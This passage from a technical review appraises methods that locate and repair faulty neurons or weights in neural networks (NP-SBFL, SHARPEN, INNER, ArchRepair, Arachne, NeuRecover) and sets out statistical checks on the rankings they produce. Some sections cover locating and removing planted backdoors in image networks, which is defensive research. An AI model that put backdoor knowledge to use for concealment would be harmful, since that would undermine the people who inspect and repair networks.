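Here xⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼₖ is its weight to neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance of k. The bracketed term is the neuron's share of the sum that k receives, much like the share in Arachne's forward impact. Apart from bias terms, the relevance in each layer adds up to the output score.

NP-SBFL then picks the critical neurons in each layer, the smallest group whose combined relevance exceeds a fraction α of the output score. The experiments used α = 0.7. For m = 1 − 2a − 2b, the wrong class leads by 3, and a and b each receive half of this lead, 1.5, as relevance. The threshold is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so neither neuron exceeds it alone and the method selects both. With α = 0.4, the threshold would be 1.2, so the method would select only one neuron and miss the other.

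The next step is to count how often each critical neuron was active on passing and failing inputs, then apply Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel. Barinel is the share of a neuron's activations that occur on failing inputs. In the small network, h2 is the only critical neuron on both failing inputs, and h3 is the only one on all four passing inputs. Tarantula gives h2 a score of 1 and h3 a score of 0, while h1 is excluded because its relevance is always 0. This calculation follows the method's prose description. The printed pseudocode checks whether a neuron is critical only on passing inputs, probably by mistake.

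Finally, NP-SBFL keeps the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer and treats them together as a suspicious pathway. But it scores each neuron separately and doesn't check that the chosen neurons in one layer strongly affect those in the next.

### Where NP-SBFL's advantage comes from

The researchers tested the pathways much as Eniser and colleagues had tested DeepFault, by altering correctly classified images to excite the suspicious neurons. They used the same six network designs for MNIST and CIFAR-10. One version of the method, NP-SBFL-GA, excites all the neurons at once. The other, NP-SBFL-MGA, excites them layer by layer, from first to last, with a penalty for switching off earlier neurons while exciting later ones.

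The table gives accuracy on the altered images, averaged over the paper's individual results for the six networks and three values of k. Lower accuracy means the altered images caused more errors.

| Neurons and how the test excites them | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFault's neurons, all at once | 62% | 72% |
| Pathway neurons, all at once | 61% | 59% |
| Pathway neurons, in stages | 33% | 27% |

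Most of the gain comes from the staged excitation. With Tarantula, switching from DeepFault's neurons to the pathway neurons makes almost no difference, while exciting the pathway neurons in stages cuts accuracy by nearly half. With Ochiai, switching to the pathway neurons does help, but less than staging does. There is no test of DeepFault's neurons excited in stages, which would show how much the choice of neurons matters, and no comparison with random neurons.

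The staged version also altered the images more. On MNIST, it changed the most affected pixel in each image by an average of 44 to 47 grey levels out of 255, compared with 25 for DeepFault. On pictures of facial expressions, the average was 158. Larger alterations tend to cause more errors whichever neurons they target.

DeepFault may also have been a weak baseline. With Ochiai and k = 1, the eight-layer MNIST network classified 56% of DeepFault's altered images correctly in this study. The figure was 10% in the original tests by Eniser and colleagues, which used the same network design and the same limit on pixel changes.

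The paper's headline result is a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for the staged version, NP-SBFL-MGA, with the Tarantula formula, against 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. These rates depend heavily on the formula. Averaging the paper's results for each formula gives DeepFault only 34% with Tarantula, and NP-SBFL-MGA only 61% with Ochiai, well below DeepFault's 90%.

The rate appears to be the share of misclassified images that activated a suspicious neuron in every layer. It doesn't count detected faults or errors. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFault with Ochiai scored 100% although the network still classified 99.24% of the altered images correctly. A high rate is easy to reach when the lists of suspicious neurons are long. On MNIST networks with 20 to 30 neurons per layer, every method scored above 99.9% with k = 10. Altered images as a whole, including those still classified correctly,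 activated the NP-SBFL-MGA pathways just as often as the misclassified ones did, at 96.9% on average with Tarantula. If this reading of the rate is right, it is no evidence that activating a pathway makes an image more likely to be misclassified.

### Ranking layers, then neurons, with SHARPEN

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* introduces SHARPEN, a tool from April 2026 that uses Deep SHAP to rank layers and then the neurons within the highest-ranked layers. SHARPEN compares inputs that violate a required property with benign inputs. For backdoors, the only case the paper works through in detail, SHARPEN also compares a clean network with the same network after an attacker has planted a backdoor.

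SHARPEN feeds both networks an image containing the trigger and uses Deep SHAP, with ordinary images as the reference, to compute how much each activation contributes to the output of interest. A layer's score is the mean absolute difference between the two networks' contributions. Within the highest-scoring layers, SHARPEN keeps the K activations whose contributions differ most between the networks. In a convolutional layer, an activation comes from a filter, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image, so the filter becomes the candidate for repair. In the paper's case study of VGG16, an image network, the two fully connected layers near the output had the highest scores. The researchers repaired these along with two late convolutional layers.

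SHARPEN repairs the chosen neurons with CMA-ES, a search method that tries random changes and learns which ones work well together. This suits neurons that cause an error jointly, because a search that adjusted a and b one at a time might never find that silencing both corrects the answer.

The need for a clean network limits what the backdoor results show. The researchers had one because they planted the backdoors themselves. An engineer who still had the clean network could use it instead of the faulty one. No equally obvious clean network exists for unfairness, or for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network. The paper doesn't explain what takes the clean network's place in those cases.

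### How much of SHARPEN's success is localisation?

In the paper, each repair's score is the percentage reduction in the unwanted behaviour minus the percentage loss of accuracy. The table compares SHARPEN's average score on each task with that of the best alternative for that task. APRNN is a repair method based on linear programming, INNER is a tool that finds faulty neurons with a probe, and IDNN freezes the outputs of suspicious neurons.

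| Task | SHARPEN | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, VGG13 | 97.8 | 93.2 (APRNN) |
| Backdoors, ResNet18 | 104.6 | 94.0 (INNER) |
| Backdoors, VGG16 | 86.6 | 83.1 (APRNN) |
| Adversarial images, 2 networks | 96.9 | 91.1 (CARE) |
| Unfairness, 5 cases | 76.2 | 64.4 (IDNN) |

A score can exceed 100 because some repairs improved accuracy. SHARPEN had the best average in every row, although one of its VGG16 repairs reduced accuracy by 11.3%. Its localisation on VGG16 took 12 seconds, while CARE's neuron-by-neuron interventions took 34,324 seconds (about nine and a half hours). But as with CARE's own results, we can't tell from comparisons of whole repairs how much the ranking contributed.

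A separate experiment comes closer. The researchers repaired the neurons that SHARPEN ranked highest, the same number of random neurons, and the neurons it ranked lowest. The share of unwanted behaviour removed was:

| Task | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial images, VGG13 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Unfairness by race, census data | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

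Repairs at the top-ranked neurons clearly work much better than repairs at random ones, but it is less clear which part of the method is responsible. The paper doesn't state whether the random neurons came from the same layers as the top-ranked ones. If they came from the whole network, choosing the right layers might explain most of the difference, and ranking neurons within those layers might add little.

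Repairing the top-ranked neurons also worked with another search method, RACOS, which reduced unfairness by 87.4% on average, compared with 78.1% for CMA-ES, but lowered accuracy somewhat more. So the success doesn't depend on one particular search. But the researchers didn't use the same search to repair neurons chosen by CARE, gradients or plain activation differences. The results therefore suggest that SHARPEN's ranking is better than chance, but give little evidence that Shapley values are better than a simpler score.

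### Finding neurons with a probe

*Interpretability based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes INNER, a tool that uses a model probe to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an unwanted behaviour. In interpretability research, a probe is usually a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. INNER uses the probe's estimates to find faulty neurons, a step that Chen and colleagues call neuron routing, and then optimises those neurons. They tested it on backdoors, adversarial images and ordinary wrong predictions.

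A probe can use many neurons at once, so it can detect a pattern that no single neuron shows. But a standard probe learns what accompanies the error, whether or not it causes the error. A probe on the last hidden layer of the small network could predict every failure from h1 alone, even though h1 has no effect on the answer.

Chen and colleagues report that other repair methods also improve when they reuse the neurons INNER found. This is the right kind of evidence for localisation, because only the choice of neurons changes and the repair step stays the same. Comparisons of whole tools, which test localisation and repair together, are less favourable to INNER. In the SHARPEN experiments, INNER's average scores for removing backdoors were 82.4 on VGG13, 94.0 on ResNet18 and 75.4 on VGG16. CARE scored 92.2, 90.1 and −1.4 on the same networks, failing almost completely on VGG16.

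### Repairing a whole block

Many image networks consist of blocks, each made up of one or more layers. In *ArchRepair* (2023), Qi, Wang and colleagues repair at the level of a block, arguing that changing a few weights in one layer ignores how layers depend on each other, while changing the whole network takes a lot of computation. They divide ResNet-18, a common image network, into six blocks.

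ArchRepair finds the vulnerable block by combining the activity of neurons on passing and failing inputs with the gradients of the weights. Qi and colleagues argue that activity counts need a large test set, and that gradients work with fewer examples but ignore correctly classified ones and can be similar for different blocks. ArchRepair then searches for a new internal structure and new weights for the block.

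They support the choice of blocks with a preliminary experiment on three sizes of ResNet. Using 100 misclassified test images, they found the neuron, layer or block with the largest gradient and trained only that part. The test accuracies below are averages of five runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a harder set of images than CIFAR-10.

| Network and data | Original | Neuron | Layer | Block | Whole network |
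|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 85.18 | 85.16 | 85.19 | 85.73 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 85.17 | 85.23 | 85.24 | 85.24 | 84.80 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 85.31 | 85.39 | 85.41 | 85.47 | 87.43 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 45.15 | 45.23 | 45.23 | 45.30 | 45.52 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 46.26 | 46.17 | 46.24 | 46.27 | 46.41 |
| ResNet-101, Tiny-ImageNet | 46.14 | 46.14 | 46.15 | 46.22 | 46.55 |

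Repairing a block was never worse than repairing a neuron or a layer, but the difference was at most 0.1 percentage points. In the first row, the block's advantage over the neuron is one image in 10,000. None of the three changed the original accuracy by more than 0.2 points, so there is little reason to prefer any of them based on this experiment. On ResNet-101 with Tiny-ImageNet, training the block also took over an hour longer than training the neuron. The experiment had no randomly chosen block for comparison, so it's unclear whether the largest gradient identified a good one.

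The full ArchRepair method does much better, with average improvements of 3.9% on clean images and 7.8% on corrupted ones. Training the selected block alone had barely helped, so much of this gain may well come from redesigning the block, although the full method also selects blocks differently.

### The price of larger units

A block that contains both a and b will capture their joint effect without anyone having to discover it, but it will also contain many neurons that have nothing to do with the error. The larger the block, the more likely it is that changing it can correct the error, and the whole network is always responsible in this sense. But an engineer learns less from being told that a larger block is responsible.

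A more useful answer would be a minimal group, which corrects the error when all its members are changed but not if any member is left out. In the first example, this group is a and b together. On F1 in the small network, h2 and h3 are each a minimal group, a difference that their equal Shapley values don't show. An engineer could look for a minimal group by silencing all the suspicious neurons, then restoring them one at a time and leaving each one restored only if the answer stays correct. In simple cases, this takes only one run per neuron. Neither NP-SBFL nor SHARPEN includes this check.

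Repairing larger units also puts more correct behaviour at risk. SHARPEN's repairs of a backdoor in VGG13 were best with K = 20 and got worse with longer lists, which the researchers attribute to unnecessary changes. But the risk didn't rise steadily with size in the ResNet experiment, where training the whole network reduced accuracy in one of the six cases and gave the largest improvement in the other five. The ResNet repairs used the full training set, while many repairs start from a handful of failures, so the amount of data may matter more than the size of the unit.

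Identifying a responsible group also takes more evidence than identifying a single neuron. A layer of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, so many pairs are likely to explain a few failing inputs equally well.

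## When is the evidence too weak to single out a neuron?

When only a few inputs fail, many individual neurons can also match the errors equally well. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, like the hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network on which Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne. One neuron causes an error and is active on all five failing inputs. The others are unrelated to the error, and each is active on a random half of all inputs. Each has a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of being active on all five failing inputs, so about 512/32 = 16 unrelated neurons match the errors as well as the one that causes them.

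Passing inputs don't always help single out the faulty neuron. If it is active on only 10 of 100 passing inputs while the other 16 neurons are each active on about 50, it stands out. But if it is also active on about 50, its hit spectrum looks like theirs. Small random differences in the counts then determine the ranking, and the faulty neuron has about a 1 in 17 chance of coming first.

The number of chance matches depends on how many failing inputs there are and how often the neurons are active:

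| Share of inputs on which each neuron is active | 2 failing inputs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.005 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| 50% | 128 | 16 | 0.5 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| 90% | 415 | 302 | 179 | 62 | 2.6 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the responsible neuron is active on every failing input and that the failing inputs are independent. If the responsible neuron is inactive on one of the five inputs, about 96 of the others are active on at least as many, at a 50% activity rate. Five video frames of the same stop sign activate nearly the same neurons, so they provide little more evidence than one frame, on which about 256 unrelated neurons would also be active.

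### Neurons that are almost always on

All neurons that are active on every input get a Tarantula score of exactly 0.5, so the score can't tell them apart, however many inputs the engineer collects.

A threshold of 0 ignores the size of the activations, which may contain much of the evidence. Suppose the responsible neuron is always on, but its value is higher on each of five failing inputs than on any of 50 passing ones. There are 3,478,761 ways to choose five inputs out of 55, so an unrelated neuron would have its five highest values on exactly the failing inputs about once in 3.5 million cases. Even among 512 neurons, a chance match is very unlikely.

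The small network from earlier sections provides much less evidence. h1 and h2 both have their two highest values on F1 and F2, but an unrelated neuron has a 1 in 15 chance of doing the same. In a layer of 512 unrelated neurons, about 34 would do so by chance.

Collecting more inputs removes chance matches, but not neurons like h1, whose activity really does accompany the error.

### Errors with unrelated causes

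Adding more failing inputs can weaken the evidence if they have different causes. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, each active on a random 10% of inputs, except that one neuron causes five errors and is active on all of them. Another neuron is very unlikely to match that by chance. If an engineer adds 40 errors that the first neuron didn't cause, it will be active on about four of them, which makes nine out of 45. About 16 of the other 511 neurons will be active on nine or more by chance, so the first neuron no longer stands out in the ranking.

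Research on language models suggests that such mixtures can be hard to notice. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied circuits, which are sets of connections that a model relies on for a task. They gave GPT-2, a small language model, 1,000 sentences in which it had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and found the circuit for each sentence. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them, even though a person would consider all the sentences one task. An average over all the sentences would describe neither group well. The study did not examine errors, but errors that look alike to an engineer could just as easily arise in different parts of a network.

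The obvious remedy is to group errors by correct class and predicted class. Arachne corrected an average of 10.8% of a random mix of CIFAR-10 errors, but 83% of those in which the network mistook cats for dogs. Better localisation may explain the difference, but a repair can also correct cat-for-dog errors by favouring cats over dogs in general.

However, sorting errors by type leaves fewer in each group. When Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on German traffic signs, most of the ten most frequent error types had only 11 to 17 examples for the repair to learn from. Arachne corrected every example of one type and none of another. For the ten most frequent types, the ratio of the repair rate on new errors to the rate on the errors used for repair averaged 0.88 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.18. On traffic signs it averaged 1.37, but the results were erratic, with a standard deviation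 of 1.63. Sohn and colleagues suspect that with so few errors the repairs were close to random or fitted only the examples used for repair.

### Arachne's test with planted faults

A fault that changes few answers also leaves little evidence. Sohn and colleagues came closest to testing this when they measured how well Arachne located faults they had planted. For each fault, they altered only one weight, so that nothing else could explain the change in answers. They chose the weight at random from those with an above-average gradient with respect to the network's output, then added noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 until at least 0.1% of the test answers changed.

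They repeated this 30 times and compared three rankings: Arachne's bidirectional method, which combines the loss gradient with forward impact; the gradient alone; and a random order. They scored each ranking by the area under its ROC curve, which plots the share of faulty weights found so far against the share of sound weights passed on the way down the ranking. With a single faulty weight, the area is the share of sound weights that rank below it, so it is 1 if the faulty weight comes first and averages 0.5 for a random order.

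| Dataset | Answers changed, average (range) | Bidirectional | Gradient alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17% (0.10–0.42%) | 0.9945 | 0.9237 | 0.4726 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61% (0.12–2.43%) | 0.9947 | 0.9880 | 0.4810 |
| German traffic signs | 4.94% (4.21–6.05%) | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.4774 |

Both methods did far better than chance. But the Fashion-MNIST network has 79,400 weights, so an area of 0.9945 means that about 440 sound weights ranked above the faulty one on average, compared with about 6,060 for the gradient alone. A few bad runs may account for much of these averages. Still, Arachne passed only about eight weights to its repair step when it worked on this network's ordinary errors, and a weight ranked 440th would not be among them.

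Sohn and colleagues suspect that the gradient does better when the altered weight changes more answers, because an influential weight tends to have a larger loss gradient. The averages fit this explanation. The gradient's score rises from 0.92 to 0.99 to 1.00 as the share of changed answers rises, while the bidirectional method does well throughout. But three averages are weak evidence, since the networks also differ in size, structure and number of classes. The researchers recorded the share for every run, so they could have checked whether the link also holds within a dataset, but they report only each dataset's average and range.

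The traffic sign figures are also strange. The noise was supposed to stop once 0.1% of answers had changed, yet every run changed at least 4.21%. Sohn and colleagues attribute this to the network's sensitivity, noting that it has more classes and less training data than the others. Even so, one would expect the noise to stop near the limit for at least a few of the 30 random weights.

The experiment may also favor these methods. Choosing weights with above-average gradients leaves out the ones a gradient is most likely to miss. Also, weights in a layer with hundreds of inputs are usually much smaller than 1, so noise of this size probably makes the altered weight one of the largest in its layer. Forward impact includes the weight itself as a factor, so the increase in the weight's size would be enough to raise it. Ranking the weights by how unusual their size is for their layer would have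 been a useful baseline.

### Do planted faults stand in for natural ones?

Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that several weights usually contribute to an error, so each has a weaker effect than the one they altered. They take the good result on Fashion-MNIST, where the altered weight changed the fewest answers, as a sign that the method can handle such cases. That result is some evidence that the method can find a fault with a weak effect, but not that it can find one spread over many weights.

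Software engineers have already had a bad experience with planted faults. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, compared seven methods on 3,242 artificial faults and 323 real ones from the same programs. They created each artificial fault by making a small change to a statement that programmers had once had to correct. The table gives the average share of a program's statements that a programmer would have to read to reach the fault, for five of the seven methods:

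| Method | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 4.49% | 7.53% |
| D* | 5.44% | 4.04% |
| Ochiai | 5.48% | 4.05% |
| Tarantula | 6.02% | 4.29% |
| MUSE | 7.87% | 20.61% |

Metallaxis and MUSE alter statements and measure how the test results change. Metallaxis was the best of the seven on artificial faults but second worst on real ones. D* was narrowly first on real faults, although the differences between D*, Ochiai and Tarantula were too small to matter. In the DeepFault experiments, D* did no better than random selection on CIFAR-10. Pearson and colleagues also retested ten comparisons from earlier papers. They confirmed seven on artificial faults but none on real faults, where four were reversed and six showed no significant difference.

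The case against Metallaxis depends partly on how the methods are compared. Metallaxis still came first on real faults when Pearson and colleagues ranked the seven methods on each fault and averaged the ranks. A minority of very poor results had worsened its average score, perhaps because 10% of real faults involve statements that tools like Metallaxis can't alter and therefore rank last.

The explanation for MUSE is more worrying for work on neural networks. If a researcher creates a fault by changing a plus to a minus, MUSE can change it back. The failing tests then pass, and MUSE ranks the faulty statement at the top. Almost no real fault can be reversed so simply. About 76% of real corrections change several statements, and 30% add missing code.

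Restoring the old value of a weight altered by noise restores every answer, so this kind of planted fault can always be fixed at one weight. Natural errors may not be fixable by changing any single weight. Correcting them may take many small changes, or the network may never have learned a necessary feature, which is the equivalent of missing code in a program. A method that looks for the weight where a change would help most could therefore do very well on planted faults and much worse on natural ones.

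Nobody can yet repeat the software comparison for neurons, because there is no collection of natural errors with known responsible neurons. Kim and colleagues' benchmark contains artificial and real faults, but these are programming mistakes, such as a wrong activation function. Backdoors are a partial substitute. Training sets the responsible weights, as it does for natural errors, but an attacker chooses what the network learns.

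### How much do rankings change with the sample?

If the evidence is too weak, a different sample of inputs should produce a noticeably different ranking of neurons. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure this for DeepFault, Arachne, CARE or similar methods. The nearest result is the 2019 test of Arachne's first version, in which 30 runs on errors of the same type selected sets of weights that only partly overlapped.

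Researchers who look for the parts of a model responsible for a task, rather than an error, have measured stability more carefully. They usually report the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists of 100 neurons each that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56.

That is about the average that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found for circuits in three small language models. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from the same data, sampling with replacement, and searched for the circuit again in each one. Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2, they measured the exact effect of each connection on each input by intervention, and the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. With a faster method that estimates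 the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A better estimate can help. Wu and colleagues average the gradients differently, and the circuits their method found in separate samples of 1,000 inputs overlapped at least as much as those from the standard method, and often more.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, provide figures for individual neurons. Their method looks for neurons that contribute consistently to a task. They used it to select the top 1% of neurons in each feed-forward layer of a language model with 4 billion parameters, first from all 378 programming problems in a test set and then from smaller subsets:

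| Problems used | Jaccard index with the full selection |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.89 |

An engineer with ten failing inputs might expect results similar to the first row, or worse. Part of the agreement is automatic because the full set contains every subset. Wang and colleagues also drew the subsets with only one random seed.

Larger units seem to be selected more consistently than neurons. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examines two language models trained on proteins and repeats its selection with five random seeds. Of the attention heads (larger components that move information between positions in the sequence) selected in any run, 83% in one model and 82% in the other were selected in at least four. For neurons, the figures were 36% and 18%. An engineer may therefore be able to name the right layer or component with some confidence when the evidence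 is too weak to name a neuron.

### Checks before trusting a ranking

The easiest check is to rerun the localisation with different passing inputs. With five failures, Arachne's comparison depends on just five randomly chosen successes. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples for circuits and tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a result stable. A stricter alternative is to keep only the neurons that every run selects, but this may leave none. NeuRecover, a repair tool that compares two versions of a network, has the same problem.

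A stable ranking can still be wrong. In the example with 512 neurons, the 16 neurons that don't cause the errors are active on all five failing inputs, whichever passing inputs the engineer draws. Leaving out one failing input at a time would not rule them out either.

New failing inputs are a better test. Each one eliminates about half of the remaining neurons that aren't responsible for the errors, so five more would leave an average of 0.5 of these neurons. An engineer who already has ten failures can rank the neurons on five and check the top candidates on the other five. Sohn and colleagues split their test data this way for most of their repairs, and the same precaution makes sense for the ranking. After the check, the engineer can use all ten failures for the final ranking.

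A comparison with random rankings shows how high a score must be to count as evidence. For spectrum-based methods, an engineer can shuffle the "passing" and "failing" labels among the inputs, recompute the scores, record the highest one, and repeat this many times. This doesn't require running the network again, because the activations stay the same. If shuffled labels often produce a top score as high as the real one, the evidence is too weak to single out a neuron. For methods that go on to intervene on or repair the selected neurons, the fair comparison is to do the same to random neurons from the same layers.

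Finally, a tool should report ties, which are common when there are few failures because many neurons then have the same counts. DeepFault breaks ties in favor of deeper layers, so its ranking doesn't show that the data left the order undecided. Pearson and colleagues instead gave tied statements their average position. If the responsible neuron were one of 17 tied for first place, all 17 would rank ninth by that rule, and a list of ten drawn from them at random would leave it out 41% of the time.

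## Can comparing two versions of a network show which weights broke it?

Programmers often find a fault by looking at what changed. If a test passed last week and fails today, the cause is probably in this week's edits, and reading those is much quicker than reading the whole program. Comparing versions is even more appealing for neural networks, because nobody can say what value a weight should have. An earlier version that answered correctly at least provides an example of weights that worked.

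If the old network classified an input correctly and the new one doesn't, something that changed between them must be the cause. But while a week's edits to a program may change only ten lines, two versions of a network usually differ in almost every weight.

### How often updates break correct answers

A regression, or negative flip, is an input that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that change in this way. A positive flip is an error that the new version corrects. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips, so accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change.

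Yan and colleagues' clearest example is a pair of ResNet-152 image networks whose training differed only in the random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of them. If half of these differences are negative flips, as the researchers assume, replacing one network with the other turns 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong, or about 2,600 of the 50,000 images. Even replacing AlexNet, an early and far less accurate network, with a ResNet-152 gave a negative flip rate of about 3%.

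Language models behave similarly. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT for several classification tasks, then retrained it with a different random seed. On the four tasks they highlight, between 2.3% and 4.2% of the answers changed from right to wrong, although accuracy never changed by more than a percentage point. On one task, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but made 2.82% of the answers wrong that had been right.

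*MUSCLE* (2024) reports flip rates above 60% for some updates of larger language models, with more flips when the new model is only slightly better. Some of the highest rates are probably due to how flips are counted. In summarisation, for example, each summary gets a continuous score, and a small drop can count as a flip.

Comparing two networks can show where they differ, but not that either one is faulty. In the ResNet example, neither network is damaged, and every regression would have been an improvement if the engineer had installed them in the opposite order.

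### How NeuRecover compares two checkpoints

*NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) compares two stages of the same training run. Training passes through the data many times, and an engineer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each pass, or epoch. In the experiments, the NeuRecover tool compares the last checkpoint with the one before it.

NeuRecover runs both checkpoints on labelled images that it keeps out of the original training. Images that went from right to wrong are the regressed inputs, and images that went from wrong to right are the improved inputs. It then gives each weight five scores:

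- the change in the weight between the two checkpoints
- the loss gradient on the regressed inputs
- the forward impact on the regressed inputs
- the loss gradient on the improved inputs
- the forward impact on the improved inputs

Forward impact here is simply the activation times the weight. For each score, NeuRecover lists the N highest-ranked weights, then combines the lists:

selected weights = (B_reg ∩ F_reg ∩ W_diff) \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp)

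B stands for the gradient lists, F for the forward impact lists and W_diff for the list of weights that changed most. The symbol ∩ keeps only the weights on both lists, and \ removes the weights on the list that follows it. NeuRecover therefore selects weights that changed a lot and matter to the regressed inputs by both measures. It rejects any that also matter to the improved inputs by both measures, because changing them could undo the last epoch's improvements.

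The method then uses the same kind of search as Arachne to find new values for the selected weights, rather than simply restoring the old ones.

### Two earlier versions of the small network

Suppose that in an earlier version of the small network, the outgoing weight of h2 was −1 instead of −2. The margin on F1 and F2 was then −2 + 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, so both answers were correct. With N = 1, this weight ranks first in change, gradient and forward impact. There are no improved inputs, so NeuRecover correctly selects it.

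Now suppose the weight on h2 was always −2, but the weight on h1 was once 3 and fell to 0. The earlier margin on F1 and F2 was 3 − 4 + 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. Restoring the old weight would correct both errors and leave P1 to P4 unchanged, since h1 is 0 on all four. The formula still selects nothing, because the weight on h1 changed most but has a forward impact of 0 in the current network, and the weight on h2 comes first on the other two lists.

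This comparison should be among the easiest, since only one weight changed. NeuRecover misses that weight because the change did its damage by removing a useful contribution. Multiplying each activation by the change in the weight, instead of by the weight itself, would rank h1 first.

### Results against Arachne and retraining

Tokui and colleagues tested three image networks (one with 8 layers, VGG16 and VGG19) on German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They compared NeuRecover with their own version of the 2019 Arachne and with retraining from scratch with some of the held-out images added. The table shows the results for networks trained for ten epochs. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of correct answers that the method broke, and the second is the percentage of errors it repaired.

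| Data and network | NeuRecover | Arachne | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 8 layers | 1.7 / 13.4 | 0.7 / 9.7 | 1.1 / 45.7 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 1.7 / 18.1 | 1.2 / 8.5 | 2.0 / 29.9 |
| Traffic signs, VGG19 | 9.2 / 8.5 | 27.1 / 13.1 | 7.1 / 12.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 5.0 / 6.0 | 13.9 / 13.0 | 11.1 / 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.1 / 16.7 | 3.8 / 10.9 | 5.1 / 36.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 8.8 / 8.6 | 38.2 / 18.4 | 6.5 / 13.8 |
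| Fashion-MNIST, 8 layers | 0.7 / 6.2 | 5.6 / 16.5 | 3.1 / 35.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 1.3 / 15.1 | 0.5 / 5.7 | 2.0 / 30.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 1.5 / 7.5 | 20.5 / 26.3 | 2.2 / 19.7 |

In tests that also included networks trained for five epochs, NeuRecover never broke more than 9.2% of the correct answers, while Arachne broke up to 39.7%. But Arachne broke fewer in 6 of the 18 settings, so NeuRecover's advantage is mostly that it avoids breaking a large share of them.

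Even with a low break rate, a repair can break more answers than it fixes, because correct answers usually far outnumber errors. In the first row, NeuRecover broke about 204 correct answers and repaired about 64 errors. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 18 settings. Retraining raised accuracy in all nine rows of the table. However, these networks had trained for only ten epochs, and Tokui and colleagues note that more training would have helped them.

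They think NeuRecover is most useful for correcting one specific type of error, such as classifying cats as dogs. In six such tests, it broke between 0.2% and 2.0% of the correct answers, compared with 2.3% to 12.7% for retraining. But it repaired only 2% to 12% of the targeted errors, while retraining repaired 9% to 36%.

### How much the training history contributes

Tokui and colleagues also ran NeuRecover without parts of its formula. When the list included weights that matter to the improved inputs, NeuRecover broke more answers in seven of nine settings, which supports excluding those weights.

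The weight differences had much less effect. Without them, NeuRecover broke fewer answers in four settings and more in five. On all three Fashion-MNIST networks, they cut the number of broken answers by more than half, but they also cut repairs by a third or more. Adding any requirement to the formula can only shorten the list of weights, and a search that may change fewer weights will probably break and repair less, regardless of how they were chosen. Replacing W_diff with a random list of the same length would show whether the size of the changes carries any information, but the experiments don't include this comparison.

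NeuRecover also changes how the search scores candidate repairs, which has nothing to do with localisation but had a larger effect. NeuRecover scores each candidate by the share of answers it corrects and preserves, whereas Arachne uses the raw numbers. Restoring Arachne's scoring at least tripled the break rate in six of the nine settings. Much of NeuRecover's advantage over Arachne may therefore come from the search.

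### Why the largest changes may not matter

The weak result for weight differences isn't surprising, because many small changes can together have more effect than one large change. Tokui and colleagues say they assume that a large difference in a weight causes the change in predictions, but they offer no evidence for it. Each training step adjusts every weight whose gradient isn't 0, so an epoch changes nearly all of them. If a neuron receives 512 inputs that are all 1, lowering every weight by 0.01 reduces its sum by 5.12. Lowering a single weight by 1 reduces the sum by only 1, but that weight would rank first by size of change.

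A large change to a weight can also have no effect on the network's output for a particular input, if the neuron that feeds the weight is off. And because training changes the weights of highly active neurons more, the largest changes may partly pick out the most active neurons, which already rank highly on the other scores.

The cause may also be in a layer that NeuRecover doesn't examine. It compares only the fully connected layers, and six of the eight layers in the smallest network are convolutional. If a change in a convolutional layer altered the features that reach the later layers, NeuRecover would still search for the responsible weights in the last two layers.

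### Lists that share no weights

Requiring several signals to agree should protect against chance matches, but it can easily leave nothing to repair. An output layer that connects 512 neurons to ten classes has 5,120 weights. If three lists of 100 weights are unrelated, the expected number of weights on all three is:

5,120 × (100 / 5,120)³ ≈ 0.04

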